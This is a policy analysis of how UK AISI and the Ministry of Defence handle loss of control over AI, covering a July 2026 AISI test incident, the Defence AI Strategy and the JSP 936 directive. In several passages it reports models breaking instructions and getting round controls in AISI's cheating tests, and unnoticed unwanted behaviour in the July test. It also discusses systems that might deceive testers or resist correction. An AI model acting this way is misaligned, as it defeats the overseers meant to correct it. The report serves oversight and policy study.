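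AISI also drew criticism for how it ran the test. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organisation Apollo Research, defended the experiment as good science but agreed that monitoring designed for it should have been running from the start. AISI accepted the point. It had general security monitoring but none designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved.

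The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing, with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned exercises (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These measures are all familiar in safety engineering, and none depends on the model having good intentions. But monitoring may not stay dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

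The investigation also brought civilian vocabulary close to that of defence. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits people have given it. The Ministry of Defence defines reliable behaviour in similar terms, so both bodies could call the July behaviour a failure of reliability, though only AISI would normally call it misalignment.

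### From safety to security

When the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the new name used "security" in the broad sense of protecting the country and the public. The institute's founding paper in 2023 had used the word more narrowly. It defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attackers, and "AI safety" as dealing with any kind of harm from AI, deliberate or accidental. Under those definitions, loss of control was a matter of safety and would have fallen outside the work of an AI Security Institute.

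A comparison of the 2023 priorities with the institute's more recent work gives a better idea of what changed:

| Priority in 2023 | Where it appears in AISI's work since the renaming |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Cyber misuse, and chemistry and biology |
| Societal impacts | Influence on people's views, emotional dependence and AI in critical sectors; no separate work listed on bias, discrimination or privacy |
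| System safety and security | Safeguards against misuse |
| Loss of control | Autonomy, alignment and control |

Bias and discrimination are the clearest omissions from UK AISI's list of research areas. The list only gives examples, so this does not prove that the work has stopped, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* has no results on either subject. In 2023, some scientists had accused the government of neglecting these harms.

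Loss of control, by contrast, has become more prominent in AISI's work. It was one of four priorities at the start, and now three of the seven research areas on AISI's list deal with it. These are alignment, "control", which covers how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned, and "autonomy", which includes the self-replication tests.

In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute lists loss of control among several "security-critical domains", recasting the risk as a security matter. But AISI still attributes the danger to models "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways", with no hostile person behind it. The intelligence-based annex of 2023 had barely allowed for such a case. The renaming therefore widened the official idea of security at least as much as it changed the idea of loss of control. It also gave AISI terms that defence and intelligence officials already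 used.

AISI tests models and also funds outside research. It has a budget of £66 million a year and is putting more than £15 million into grants. Alignment is one of the fields where it seeks solutions, but the grant total covers several risks, so the amount for alignment is unclear from that figure.

### Testing without powers

AISI receives advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers, as CTech noted in its coverage of the July incident. In 2023 the leading companies promised the institute's predecessor priority access to their systems, but officials said only that they would "seek" the same for the institute. A company could therefore refuse access, or release a model after AISI had found something alarming in it, and AISI would have no power to prevent either. Kieran Zucker objected in 2023 that the government had a way to find problems but none to limit the harm,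 and that objection applies here.

Voluntary access could also make an institute reluctant to embarrass the companies it depends on, though the evidence is mixed. AISI wrote the *Frontier AI Trends Report* to show general trends and expressly not to compare particular models or developers. In 2026, however, it named models and published failure rates that were very unflattering to Anthropic, which had worked closely with AISI on the investigation.

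In the founding paper, officials argued that governments could write effective regulation only if they knew more about the technology, and that most tests of advanced AI were then being done inside the companies, where nobody else could check the results. Government testers would be free of commercial pressure and could use secret national security knowledge that no private tester should have. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) makes a similar case for publishing the results, as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation".

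This answer was stronger in 2023, when there was little evidence to base rules on, than it is after three years of testing. AISI has since shown that it can find dangerous behaviour and report it publicly. After July 2026 it could change its own test conditions, but only Anthropic could decide whether to change Mythos 5.

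## How the 2022 Defence AI Strategy treats unexpected AI behaviour

The Ministry of Defence has more power than AISI over the systems it buys and runs, because it can refuse to use one it does not trust. Its 2022 strategy is mostly a plan for using AI quickly and well, and it mainly addresses failures that concern a user of AI.

### What the ministry saw as the danger

Most of the threats in the strategy come from adversaries who might use or attack AI. In the foreword, Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, complains that people speak of AI "all too often" as a potential threat, but agrees that it is one "in the hands of our adversaries". The Ministry of Defence notes that Russia was flight-testing the Okhotnik, a 25-ton jet drone that it claimed had some artificial intelligence. Houthi forces in Yemen had badly damaged a Saudi frigate in 2017 with an uncrewed boat full of explosives, and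 the spread of AI could give such groups far more dangerous weapons. The ministry also expected enemies to attack British AI, for instance by poisoning its training data. It described these threats as "not a hypothetical future but the here and now", whereas sixteen months later civilian officials used the word "hypothetical" for catastrophic loss of control.

The ministry also expected AI to make fighting too fast for people to react in time, and warned that Britain must adapt or "increasingly fall behind our allies and competitors".

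A third worry, public consent, is most prominent in the companion policy, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). It says that if the ministry fails to deal with AI's risks to people, it could lose public consent and encourage others to behave irresponsibly. The ministry also needed the goodwill of companies and universities, which build most of the technology. Part of the case for safety is therefore that unsafe AI would slow adoption, but the policy also asks teams to put human life and wellbeing first, while taking account of military necessity.

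A sentence in the strategy's passage on deterrence begins "As an enabling technology, AI is not itself a threat". The ministry goes on to say that it will use AI to reduce the threats it faces, that adversaries will probably use AI to do more harm, and that Britain will identify those who use AI irresponsibly and respond. Deterrence only works on someone who can weigh up the consequences, so a threat in this passage has to come from a person or a state. The ministry is not claiming that AI cannot go wrong, and two paragraphs earlier it warns that AI could encourage "machine-speed escalation". But the sentence does show that officials treated hostile use of AI as a matter for deterrence and failures of Britain's own AI as a matter for safety and assurance.

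### The comparison with electricity

In the companion policy, officials borrow the AI researcher Andrew Ng's description of AI as "the new electricity". People planning a new warship start with what they want it to do, not with whether a ship with electricity in it can be safe. Engineers deal with safety during design, manufacture, use and disposal, and if they run into trouble, the navy can change its procedures or pay for more research. The UK Ministry of Defence wanted to treat AI the same way. Safety would come from "Defence-wide processes" rather than "early self-imposed limitations", which officials thought would be arbitrary, constraining and soon out of date.

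There is a good argument for not setting a general limit. AI has uses ranging from stock forecasts to missile defence, and the same image-recognition software can be harmless in a warehouse and lethal on a drone. A general limit written in 2022 could also easily have been wrong by 2023. Officials can still reject a proposal under this process, because they accept that some ideas "may prove impossible to deliver in a safe and responsible manner".

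The comparison between AI and electricity is weakest on how well engineers understand failures. Electricians know how circuits fail, and a fuse cuts the current whatever the circuit is for. The policy concedes that there are "important differences" but does not list them. The strategy does give one, which is that AI systems present "fundamentally different testing and assurance challenges", partly because it can be hard to explain why a system made a decision. If engineers do not yet have good tests, a process that depends on testing is a poor substitute for early limits.

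The Defence AI Strategy describes AI safety as broadly "not a new challenge for the Department". The ministry already handles explosives, submarines and fast jets. Its Defence Safety Authority sets and enforces safety rules, and the authority's investigators can examine accidents involving AI. The strategy applies to AI the existing defence principle that teams must make each risk from dangerous equipment as low as reasonably practical. To do this, teams need some estimate of the risk. Risks are easier to estimate for ammunition stores, which have a long record of accidents, than for software that may keep learning after it enters service. The ministry recognised this difficulty and promised new methods and testing throughout a system's life.

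### The six challenges

The companion policy lists six challenges for teams that adopt AI:

- *Algorithmic bias.* Skewed training data could lead to discrimination and do more harm to some groups than others.
- *Responsibility and accountability.* If AI makes or recommends decisions, a gap could open between the system and the commander who is responsible for it.
- *Unpredictability.* Some systems may behave unpredictably, especially in new or complex settings, or as they learn.
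- *Unintended consequences and incentives.* A system could have side effects on how people behave, or on other systems.
- *People implications.* AI can take over "dull, dirty or dangerous" tasks, which changes what the department should expect of its staff.
- *Human control.* Teams need to work out the right form of human involvement for each use.

The list was partly civilian in origin. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a civilian government body, spent 18 months working with the ministry on its ethical principles, and the two consulted more than 100 experts, including critics of defence. The CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) names very similar problems: unpredictability, responsibility gaps and "potential reductions of human control".

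Unpredictability is the closest of the six to misalignment, but it covers any behaviour people did not expect, whatever the cause. A misaligned system can also be quite predictable, like the video app that shows people infuriating videos every night. The word "incentives" could also mislead anyone who knows the civilian debate, because the policy uses it for the ways AI might change people's behaviour, while misalignment researchers worry about what training rewards in the AI.

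### Why a system might behave unexpectedly

The strategy discusses unexpected behaviour mainly in a passage on building confidence between states. The Ministry of Defence expected growing numbers of AI-enabled forces in the field, operating at increasing speed and sometimes showing "unexpected behaviours". The strategy lists four causes: deliberate intent, unforeseen interactions between systems, hacking or other manipulation by an enemy, and malfunction.

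One of the strategy's examples, the Royal Navy's three autonomous boats for hunting sea mines, can show what each cause would include. One person could set the mission, and the AI software would revise the plan as the boats worked. Suppose the boats report an area clear without properly searching one patch of it.

| Cause in the strategy | How it could explain the missed patch | Could it include an unintended goal? |
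|---|---|---|
| Intention | A commander ordered it, to mislead an enemy | No, because the goal is the commander's |
| System interactions | Each boat wrongly took the patch to be another boat's job | Possibly, but all three boats could have the right goal |
| Cyber-attack or other manipulation | An enemy corrupted the training data | Yes, but only a goal that somebody planted |
| Malfunction | A sonar failed | Only if "malfunction" has a wide meaning |

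Another possible explanation is that the developers scored the software on the area it cleared per hour, and it learned to count doubtful patches as clear. In that case nobody ordered the behaviour, no enemy was involved, and every part worked as the developers had trained it to. Officials could still call this a malfunction if the word covers any failure to do what the navy wanted. The companion policy partly supports that reading, because it requires AI systems to "perform as expected" as well as to meet their design criteria. But the strategy says malfunctions are especially likely if people compromise safety standards "in the rush to field new battlefield capability", which suggests the word refers more to poor workmanship than to a capable system with the wrong aim.

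Other parts of the strategy assume that people will set the goals. On its scale of autonomy, the most independent systems make their own decisions "within human-defined goals", and the accompanying diagram places "general AI" at that level. The ministry also writes that machines are good at "doing things right" and people at "doing the right things". A year later, the civilian paper described how AI systems could have unintended goals, which casts doubt on this division of labour.

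The 2022 Defence AI Strategy shows knowledge of AI safety research. It expects suppliers to keep up with "cutting-edge research on technical AI safety" and with interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. It also requires them to tell the ministry about their systems' limitations and their own uncertainties. It includes Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk among Britain's national strengths in AI. The lack of a clear category for unintended goals was therefore probably not due to ignorance of the idea.

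The ministry was more worried about the consequences of unexpected behaviour than about the behaviour itself. A rival state could mistake a drone's odd manoeuvre for an attack. The strategy warns that a growing number of autonomous platforms, with less human involvement in operations "or even control over" them, could create "spirals of violence and escalation". This is the closest the strategy comes to the civilian idea of loss of control. People hand decisions to machines, which then react to one another faster than anyone can step in. This could happen even if each side's system did exactly what its owners wanted.

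The Defence AI Strategy proposes mostly diplomatic remedies. They include codes of conduct, other measures to build confidence between states, shared methods for testing and for reviewing weapons, and talks with potential adversaries. These could stop a misunderstanding from turning into a war, but most of them would not make unexpected AI behaviour less likely.

### What human control means

The civilian papers define control over an AI system as the ability to constrain or correct it, while human control in the defence policy mostly means a commander's authority over a weapon. Under that authority, a person decides how to use the weapon and is responsible for the result. The UK Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. People can be involved by supervising the weapon live or by setting the limits within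 which it works.

The policy gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles. Its defences may have to detect the missiles and open fire before a person could react, so the ship could be lost if somebody had to approve each shot. The crew would instead control the system in advance, for example by deciding when to switch it on and what it may fire at. Officials prefer people and machines to work as a team, and do not treat more autonomy as better in itself. They say Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

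This idea of control comes largely from the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm. The ministry holds that people must remain responsible for meeting these requirements, and it reviews every new weapon to check that its use would be lawful.

But a captain can be fully responsible for a system that does not stop when told to. Limits that people set in advance only work if the system stays within them. Engineers can fit a physical stop to a ship's gun so that it cannot turn towards the bridge, but some of an AI agent's limits may only be instructions. All five models in AISI's cheating tests sometimes broke such instructions. Those models were not weapons, so the results don't show how a ship's defences would behave, but they do show that setting a limit is not enough to enforce it.

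The policy partly covers this gap. Under its principle of responsibility, one of five ethical principles, the officer in charge of a system's risks should not accept the system unless satisfied that they can "exercise control commensurate with the various risks". This requires the officer to be able to control the system, as well as to have authority over it. If officers applied the principle strictly, they would have to reject a system they could not correct, even if nobody was to blame for its wrong goals.

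The strategy separately promises that, whatever use Britain makes of AI in its strategic systems, the Ministry of Defence will ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The strategy also encourages other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. The comparison with electricity is an argument against limits like this one, which officials fixed in advance for all future technology instead of leaving it to the design process.

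The promise covers who decides to launch nuclear weapons, and the words "regardless of any use of AI" allow for AI in nuclear systems. A prime minister could have sole authority to launch and still rely on a false warning from a system that used AI. The ministry recognised that AI might speed up a crisis, but also that it might give leaders better information and so make a mistake less likely. It promised to study how AI affects nuclear weapons, space and cyber operations together.

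### "Extreme and even existential risks"

The strategy twice promises to consider "extreme and even existential risks", once in the executive summary and once in the chapter on future security policy. An existential risk is usually one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, so the ministry did not see AI only as equipment that might break. The ministry published the strategy in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and more than a year before the civilian discussion paper.

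The strategy does not explain which risks it means by "extreme and even existential". The dangers it describes around the second promise are disinformation that could "overwhelm and paralyse" national decision-making, shortages of computer chips, and new weapons of mass destruction. An AI that escapes human control could fit the phrase, but the ministry does not mention one there.

Some work does follow from the promise. The ministry says it will:

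- follow developments in AI through its science and technology programme and through outside experts
- adapt its risk management to the uncertainty
- give central government advice based on wargames, scenarios and "red-teaming", in which people test a plan by attacking it
- carry out strategic studies with allies, universities and civil society
- learn from industries such as finance, which have rules to limit sudden shocks.

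All of this is research and advice. The strategy names no official or team to lead on extreme risks and sets aside no money for them. Nor are they among its four immediate priorities, which are better data, the Defence AI Centre, the responsible-use policy, and plans for technology and programmes. The missing budget is weak evidence of neglect, because the strategy gives few sums for any of its promises. The lack of a named lead is stronger evidence, because the ministry does name who is responsible for other tasks, from AI skills to technical standards. Extreme risks fall to the two leaders who oversee all AI work in defence, the second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant) and the vice chief of the defence staff. They were to review progress every year and the strategy itself after two years.

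The UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel helped with the ethical principles, but the ministry records that the panel had no part in creating ministry policy on AI safety or autonomous weapons.

### Criticism of pace and assurance

Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and two other research centres, responded within about a week in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*. They were "particularly pleased" that the ministry recognised the serious risks of using AI in defence, and stressed that danger can come from the unintended consequences of increasingly powerful AI as well as from adversaries. They had commented on drafts of the strategy and were advising the ministry on how to reduce risks. They counted the promise on existential risks among the commitments that reflected their recommendations, so this promise, the line in the strategy that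 sounds most like a civilian document, may owe something to outside advice.

Whittlestone and colleagues mainly questioned how the ministry would adopt AI "at pace and scale" when it also said that AI needed new kinds of testing. They argued that the existing safety rules, which the ministry repeatedly promised to apply, would often be insufficient for modern AI, and asked it to commit to re-examining them. They also asked how it would avoid using AI too early in weapons and command systems, and said that proper assurance might require "strategic patience".

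The 2022 Defence AI Strategy asks staff to tolerate more risk and "learn by doing", but tells suppliers that defence may have to accept fewer failures than commercial customers do. It wants some algorithms tested and delivered within hours, yet it attributes malfunctions to haste. The ministry could reply that these statements apply to different systems. A team can risk experimenting with a tool that predicts when lorries will need repairs, and the strategy does recommend starting with simple projects. It also argues that clear safety rules speed up adoption because they give teams and suppliers confidence. This is plausible for lorries, but it does not settle what to do when a weapon is needed urgently and nobody yet knows how to test it.

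Whittlestone and colleagues also wanted the ministry to set some red lines in advance, because AI systems vary so much. A simple statistical model that never changes after training is very different from a system that goes on learning in the field. This point directly challenged the comparison with electricity. They also said it was unclear how the ministry would recognise extreme risks in practice. Work on these risks might need different experts from those who deal with everyday failures, so they proposed a separate advisory panel and offered to help with it.

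### Later defence studies

Two later documents show how defence thinking about the future developed after the civilian papers came out. *GST 7* (2024) is the seventh edition of Global Strategic Trends, a study of the world up to 2055 by the UK Ministry of Defence's own think tank. It isn't official policy, but planners use it, and it could include speculation.

In its chapters on technology and conflict, the study mostly attributes the dangers of AI to people and to slow regulation. It says that AI is developing faster than the rules for it, and that "the manipulation of artificial intelligence for malicious or unethical purposes" will become widespread. It also says that cyber attacks could one day do damage of "existential proportions", particularly if AI expands what attackers can do, which again treats AI as a tool that people use. Elsewhere, it warns in a single sentence that advances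 in AI "could result in new disruptive shocks", but describes none.

In the study, the UK Ministry of Defence also considers AI that can write its own code or develop itself, and calls this "not an implausible development". AISI's founders had considered a similar possibility in 2023. The ministry adds that algorithms may know more about people than people know about themselves, and expects this to create pressure to restrict AI.

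One of the study's 22 trends is that societies and economies will become increasingly "artificial intelligence-dependent". The civilian account describes such dependence as the way people gradually hand over control, but the study's technology chapter links automation to job losses and instability, not to a society that can no longer change course. The timing of the research may partly explain this difference. The study came out almost a year after the Bletchley summit, but its early findings had fed into a government review in 2023, so much of the research predated the summit.

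The UK government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) was led by three outsiders: a former NATO secretary general, a retired general and a foreign policy expert. Its forewords and opening chapter identify the dangers as Russia, other hostile states, nuclear weapons and cyber attacks, and present AI as one of the things that will make British forces more lethal. The review says that military power now depends on networks of crewed and autonomous equipment, "with military systems making decisions at machine-speed". In 2022 the Ministry of Defence had described machine speed as both a military necessity and a possible cause of escalation, but the review's opening pages present only the military advantage.

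Ministers accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations. According to LincsOnline, the review made a "shift towards greater use of autonomy and artificial intelligence" an immediate priority for the armed forces. The pressure for speed that Whittlestone and colleagues questioned in 2022 has since grown. In June 2026, Ministry of Defence leaders told staff that AI models' capabilities were doubling every four months.

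## How the Ministry of Defence's rules for dependable AI work

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, is the main check on this pressure for speed. It turns the 2022 policy into a procedure. It doesn't list forbidden systems, because officials think compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. As in the 2022 policy, officials accept that some ideas may be impossible to deliver safely, but they think it "much more likely" that a team could deliver any given idea by following the process.

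For example, suppose a team wants software that spots mines in sonar images from the navy's mine-hunting boats and decides where each boat should search next.

### What the rules cover

The mine-hunting software would clearly be in scope. The directive's examples include object recognition in surveillance equipment, learning algorithms in autonomous systems, language models for personnel work, and tools that suggest plans to commanders. Search engines and predictive text are out of scope. So are common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, if their output carries little risk. A chatbot could therefore be out of scope for tidying up a newsletter but in scope for helping to plan fuel deliveries. The directive recommends, but does not strictly require, that teams bring older AI still in use into line as far as they can.

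The directive uses "dependability" to mean how far a user can rely on a system in a given context, and sets no scale for it. Confidence in the system must match how heavily people rely on it, and the risk owner judges whether the evidence is good enough. In a fast-changing war zone, the evidence may be thin. The owner does not have to wait for the uncertainty to be resolved, but must understand it and warn everyone involved in operating the system.

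Much of the evidence concerns the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed and tested to work. For the boats, these might include certain depths, types of seabed and kinds of mine. Officials do not expect AI to be reliable outside its domain, or free of errors inside it. Teams must define the domain, explain it to operators, and limit what the system can do by place, time or function. They might confine the boats to one bay, or let them find mines but not detonate them.

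If the navy bought the software from a company that surveys the seabed for wind farms, the team would also have to identify the "military delta", the ways military conditions differ from civilian ones. One difference is that an enemy might lay decoys to fool the software.

### The principles and the risk rating

The team then has to apply the five ethical principles from the 2022 policy:

- *Human-centricity.* Teams assess the good and bad effects on everyone involved, including the targets of military action.
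- *Responsibility.* Identified people answer for what the system does and have clearly defined means of controlling it.
- *Understanding.* People understand the system and its outputs well enough for their own role.
- *Bias and harm mitigation.* Those in charge act to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended biases and harms, including any that appear as the system learns.
- *Reliability.* Teams can demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

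The principle of understanding is weaker than it sounds. Officials concede that it may be impossible to explain a particular decision in terms a person could follow, and write that what matters is how effectively the system performs. This approach relies heavily on testing. It also makes a wrong goal harder to find, because a system can perform well for a long time while pursuing something slightly different from what its owners want.

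The team carries out an ethical risk assessment at the start of the project and again whenever the project changes materially. The team rates the risk from minor to critical by combining the likelihood of harm with its severity. Minor and moderate risks stay with the part of the department that runs the project, in this case the navy. Major risks go to department-wide bodies that approve requirements and investments. The highest risks go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI that plays a part in attacks gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses. The detailed toolkit for these assessments is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page on a military AI ethics site made with Dstl, so outsiders cannot work out what rating the boats would get.

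The rating depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls are in place "and working as intended". This is sensible for a boat with a mechanical speed limiter, because an engineer can check the limiter. It is poorly suited to a system that may get round its controls, as all five models sometimes did in AISI's cheating tests. A team that assumed the controls would work could rate such a system too low and send it for approval to someone too junior. A careful team would test the controls separately before relying on them in the rating, but the directive does not explicitly require this.

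Some risks are too high for anyone to approve. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, people must safely halt development or use until they can manage the risk. They must also withdraw any system in use that goes outside acceptable bounds. This rule applies whatever the cause, so it would cover a misaligned system, but it relies on somebody noticing the problem and being able to stop the system.

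A team may also be unable to meet a requirement. For instance, there may be too few real examples of a new enemy mine for the team to gather the data it would normally need. The directive then lets it adapt, or "tailor", the requirement and manage the extra risk along with the others. This is reasonable, because not every requirement suits every kind of AI. But no requirement is marked as exempt from tailoring, so a "must" in the directive can become a duty to assess the risk of not complying. The section on assurance sets a limit by saying that teams must not adopt AI if it is too unpredictable or complex to assure and the risk is too great.

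### Autonomy and the House of Lords

In the directive, an autonomous system is one that can act on high-level goals from human operators and choose between courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control", although both may still be present. Its overall activity may be predictable while its individual actions are not. It may also learn to change its actions without human intervention.

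In the civilian papers, an AI system that could operate without human oversight would be a cause for concern, but the ministry's rules treat this ability as a design property for engineers to manage. The two views are compatible because not needing oversight is different from evading it. A boat that keeps searching when its radio link fails does not need oversight, whereas one that ignores an order to come home is evading it. The definition leaves open whether an autonomous system might ignore such an order. Officials recognise that greater autonomy leaves less room for human decisions, and teams must take this into account.

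Only nine months earlier, the government had refused to define autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee had asked for a working definition in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, arguing that Britain could not make meaningful policy on such weapons without one. The committee proposed to call a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once switched on, it could identify, select and attack targets with lethal force and no further human intervention. It also wanted a category for partly autonomous weapons because, as UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* explains, it saw autonomy as a spectrum.

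The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) gives two main reasons for refusing to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. Officials feared that others would use one as the starting point for a treaty banning some weapons, at a time when Russia was at war in Ukraine. They also objected that the committee's wording described what a weapon could do but not the controls on it, so a ban might cover a weapon that its users never allowed to act alone. The second reason is better, but the refusal makes it harder for outsiders to check the ministry's promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons, because there is no agreed test of what would break it. The ministry did write a workable description for its own staff in the directive.

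The committee and ministers disagreed less about human control. The committee thought it was hard to define, because the right amount depends on factors such as the system's complexity, the operator's training and how long the weapon is in use. Ministers agreed that human control should cover a weapon's whole life, through measures such as testing and training before use, limits on the system's settings during use, and investigations afterwards. They would accept more autonomy in a fight at sea than in a crowded city. They also broadly agreed that operators need enough training to have the confidence and ability to override a weapon's decisions. Neither side discussed a weapon that might resist being overridden.

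The peers also warned that testing an autonomous weapon against every situation it might meet "may be impossible", but insisted that only sufficiently reliable and predictable systems should enter service. The UK Government replied that its existing testing was robust and promised to review it. The directive later adopted a looser standard of predictability. Its reliability principle says a system's outputs need not be entirely predictable as long as its behaviour meets "the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria". This is reasonable for the boats, since the navy cares about clearing mines, not the exact path each boat takes. It is riskier for a system that could achieve the intended outcome by harmful means, unless the team sets criteria that rule out those means.

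The committee also asked what would trigger a new legal review of a weapon that keeps learning after it enters service. Ministers answered that a new review would be appropriate if an update made "material changes" to the weapon, but they did not set a threshold. Many small changes could therefore add up to a different weapon without any one of them prompting a review.

In Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*, critics said the reply merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen. That criticism is fair on definitions but less fair on testing and oversight, where the government accepted several recommendations and the directive followed.

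### Tests, monitoring and security

With ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that meet it, but they often cannot do this with machine learning. No line in the mine-hunting software describes a mine, because the software learned what mines look like from thousands of images. The directive instead requires the team to show that its training method and data together meet the intent of the requirement.

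The team needs separate sets of data to train and check the software. It trains the software on one set and uses another to decide when to stop training. A different team then checks the result on a third set, which it should collect separately if possible. The checks must cover the whole operational design domain, including its edges and realistic unusual cases. The team must also show that the software behaves safely when it meets something outside the domain, such as a shipwreck full of mine-shaped barrels. After any update, it must test the old abilities as well as the new ones.

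Where AI replaces people or older technology, the team may be able to argue that it is at least as safe as what it replaces. This stops the ministry from holding AI to an impossible standard. However, AI might fail as often as human sonar operators but in different ways, for example by missing the same mine on every boat at once. The directive partly addresses this by requiring a separate analysis of the hazards that AI introduces.

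That analysis feeds into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Two defence standards apply. Defence Standard 00-056 covers the safety of whole systems and defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, whatever the cause. Defence Standard 00-055 covers software, but machine learning is the only form of AI it addresses. Teams using other forms have to work out some of the extra requirements themselves.

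Once a system is in use, staff must monitor both its performance and its surroundings, each at an "appropriate" rate. For important or risky decisions, an expert should also check the output. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that a system that tested well can fail six months later, and that the ministry has not yet turned its monitoring rule into concrete contract terms. The rate of monitoring matters because unwanted behaviour can go unnoticed, as it did for up to three days in AISI's July 2026 test.

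Monitoring also depends on what the ministry records. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm while planning to automate more of its targeting. If nobody counts the civilians a weapon injures, its performance figures could look good even when it injures many.

The security rules mainly deal with attacks by enemies. Teams must protect training data from tampering, look for inputs that could trick the AI, and analyse weaknesses in the supply chain. Officials add that a system "may need to be self-defending and self-monitoring, with minimal manual interference". They mean defence against hackers, who can act faster than any administrator. But a system that defends itself needs a reliable way to tell an intruder from its owner, or it could lock out the people meant to correct it.

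### Which kinds of lost control the rules could catch

Although the ministry wrote these rules for other purposes, many of them would help against loss of control:

| How people might lose control | Rules that could catch it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff come to depend on a system and forget how to do without it | Teams analyse which jobs to give to people and which to AI, and training includes falling back on other methods | Dependence that builds up across many projects, each of them acceptable |
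| Training produces a goal nobody intended | Teams should justify the measures they train towards, and must check that they built what users need | A goal that gives good results in every test |
| An enemy plants a harmful goal | Teams trace where data came from and analyse threats | Tampering too subtle to find |
| Several systems set each other off | Teams must consider emergent effects and failures that spread | Interactions with allied or enemy systems that nobody could test |
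| A system behaves well in tests and differently in service | Staff monitor its performance | Harmful behaviour that does not lower the measured performance |
| A system resists correction | Limits on its behaviour, clear means of control, and withdrawal from use | A system able to get round those limits |

The rules are strongest on problems caused by someone else, such as an enemy tampering with the data. They also do more about gradual dependence on AI than the civilian tests, because the ministry can study its own staff at work. But planning for the effect on jobs and skills is only recommended. Each project team looks mostly at its own system, although senior officers must have some way to identify risks from other projects.

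The directive does not mention deception by an AI system, unintended goals or resistance to being shut down. Its closest passage on deception warns that plausible but wrong answers from generative AI may mislead operators, but this concerns error. Its closest passage on unintended goals notes that AI may respond to different features of the data than a person would, which is how goal misgeneralisation can begin. For example, if every mine in the training images lay on sand, the software might learn to look for sand. The directive treats this as a reason to check artificial data carefully, not as a sign that a capable system might pursue the wrong aim.

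A team that followed the rules conscientiously could still find all three problems, especially through the rules on hazards and on behaviour outside the domain, but it would have to think of the problems itself. For example, testing for deception requires checking whether a system behaves differently when it detects a test, and nothing in the directive would prompt a team to check this.

The government's reply to the Lords had suggested that defence policy might be linked more closely to the civilian work. The peers wanted ministers to apply the Bletchley Declaration to defence. Ministers answered that its principles already matched the ministry's, since both aimed at human-centric, trustworthy, safe and responsible AI, but that they would consider applying them "more explicitly" when they updated defence AI policy. They also said the ministry would work with AISI to understand threats from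 frontier AI. The directive, published nine months after the reply, mentions neither Bletchley nor AISI.

### How far the rules are in use

The Ministry of Defence began applying the directive before publishing it. The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, among the first to apply it, briefed the ministry's ethics panel on their progress in May 2024. The minutes of that meeting include a warning that "responsible AI is not free", because it needs money for training, skills and technical assurance.

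By October 2025, 17 defence organisations had appointed Responsible AI Senior Officers, including the Army, the nuclear weapons maker AWE and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. Each organisation must send the second permanent secretary an annual statement on how it is following the rules, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. In its summary of these statements, the Ministry of Defence says its use of responsible AI practices is at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A minority reported that they were not yet using AI.

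The officers make sure that their organisation has the right people, processes and routes for passing problems upwards, but they do not test or certify systems. Project teams and risk owners therefore make the technical judgements, and every statement identified a shortage of qualified experts. The shortage is probably the most serious weakness in practice, because the directive relies heavily on people to decide what is "appropriate" or "commensurate" with the risk. A defence minister, Luke Pollard, said in October 2025 that bought-in AI must meet the same standards as AI developed inside the ministry, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). An organisation without experts will struggle to tell whether it does, and the ministry admits that some organisations lack the maturity to be "intelligent customers" of AI.

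The ministry concludes that each organisation's governance matches its level of AI activity. This is hard to check because the published summary omits how many systems received each risk rating, how many requirements teams tailored, and whether anyone has ever halted a system. Its evidence also comes from the organisations' own accounts of themselves. The missing figures would be useful because the ministry had more than 400 AI initiatives under way that year (Du Parcq, 2025, *Leading with integrity in defence AI*).

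The directive requires staff to clearly label any document they produce with the help of AI, and its own foreword carries such a label. In *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, Thomas (2026) reports learning from a freedom of information request that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to check what AI produces. Staff may well be labelling their documents correctly, but headquarters has no central record that would show it.

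Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call on the new government to invest in mandatory testing and in openness about how it uses AI. The ministry's written rules already require much of this testing. Their case for openness is stronger, because the public can read the requirements but cannot see how often teams meet them.

### New guidance in 2026

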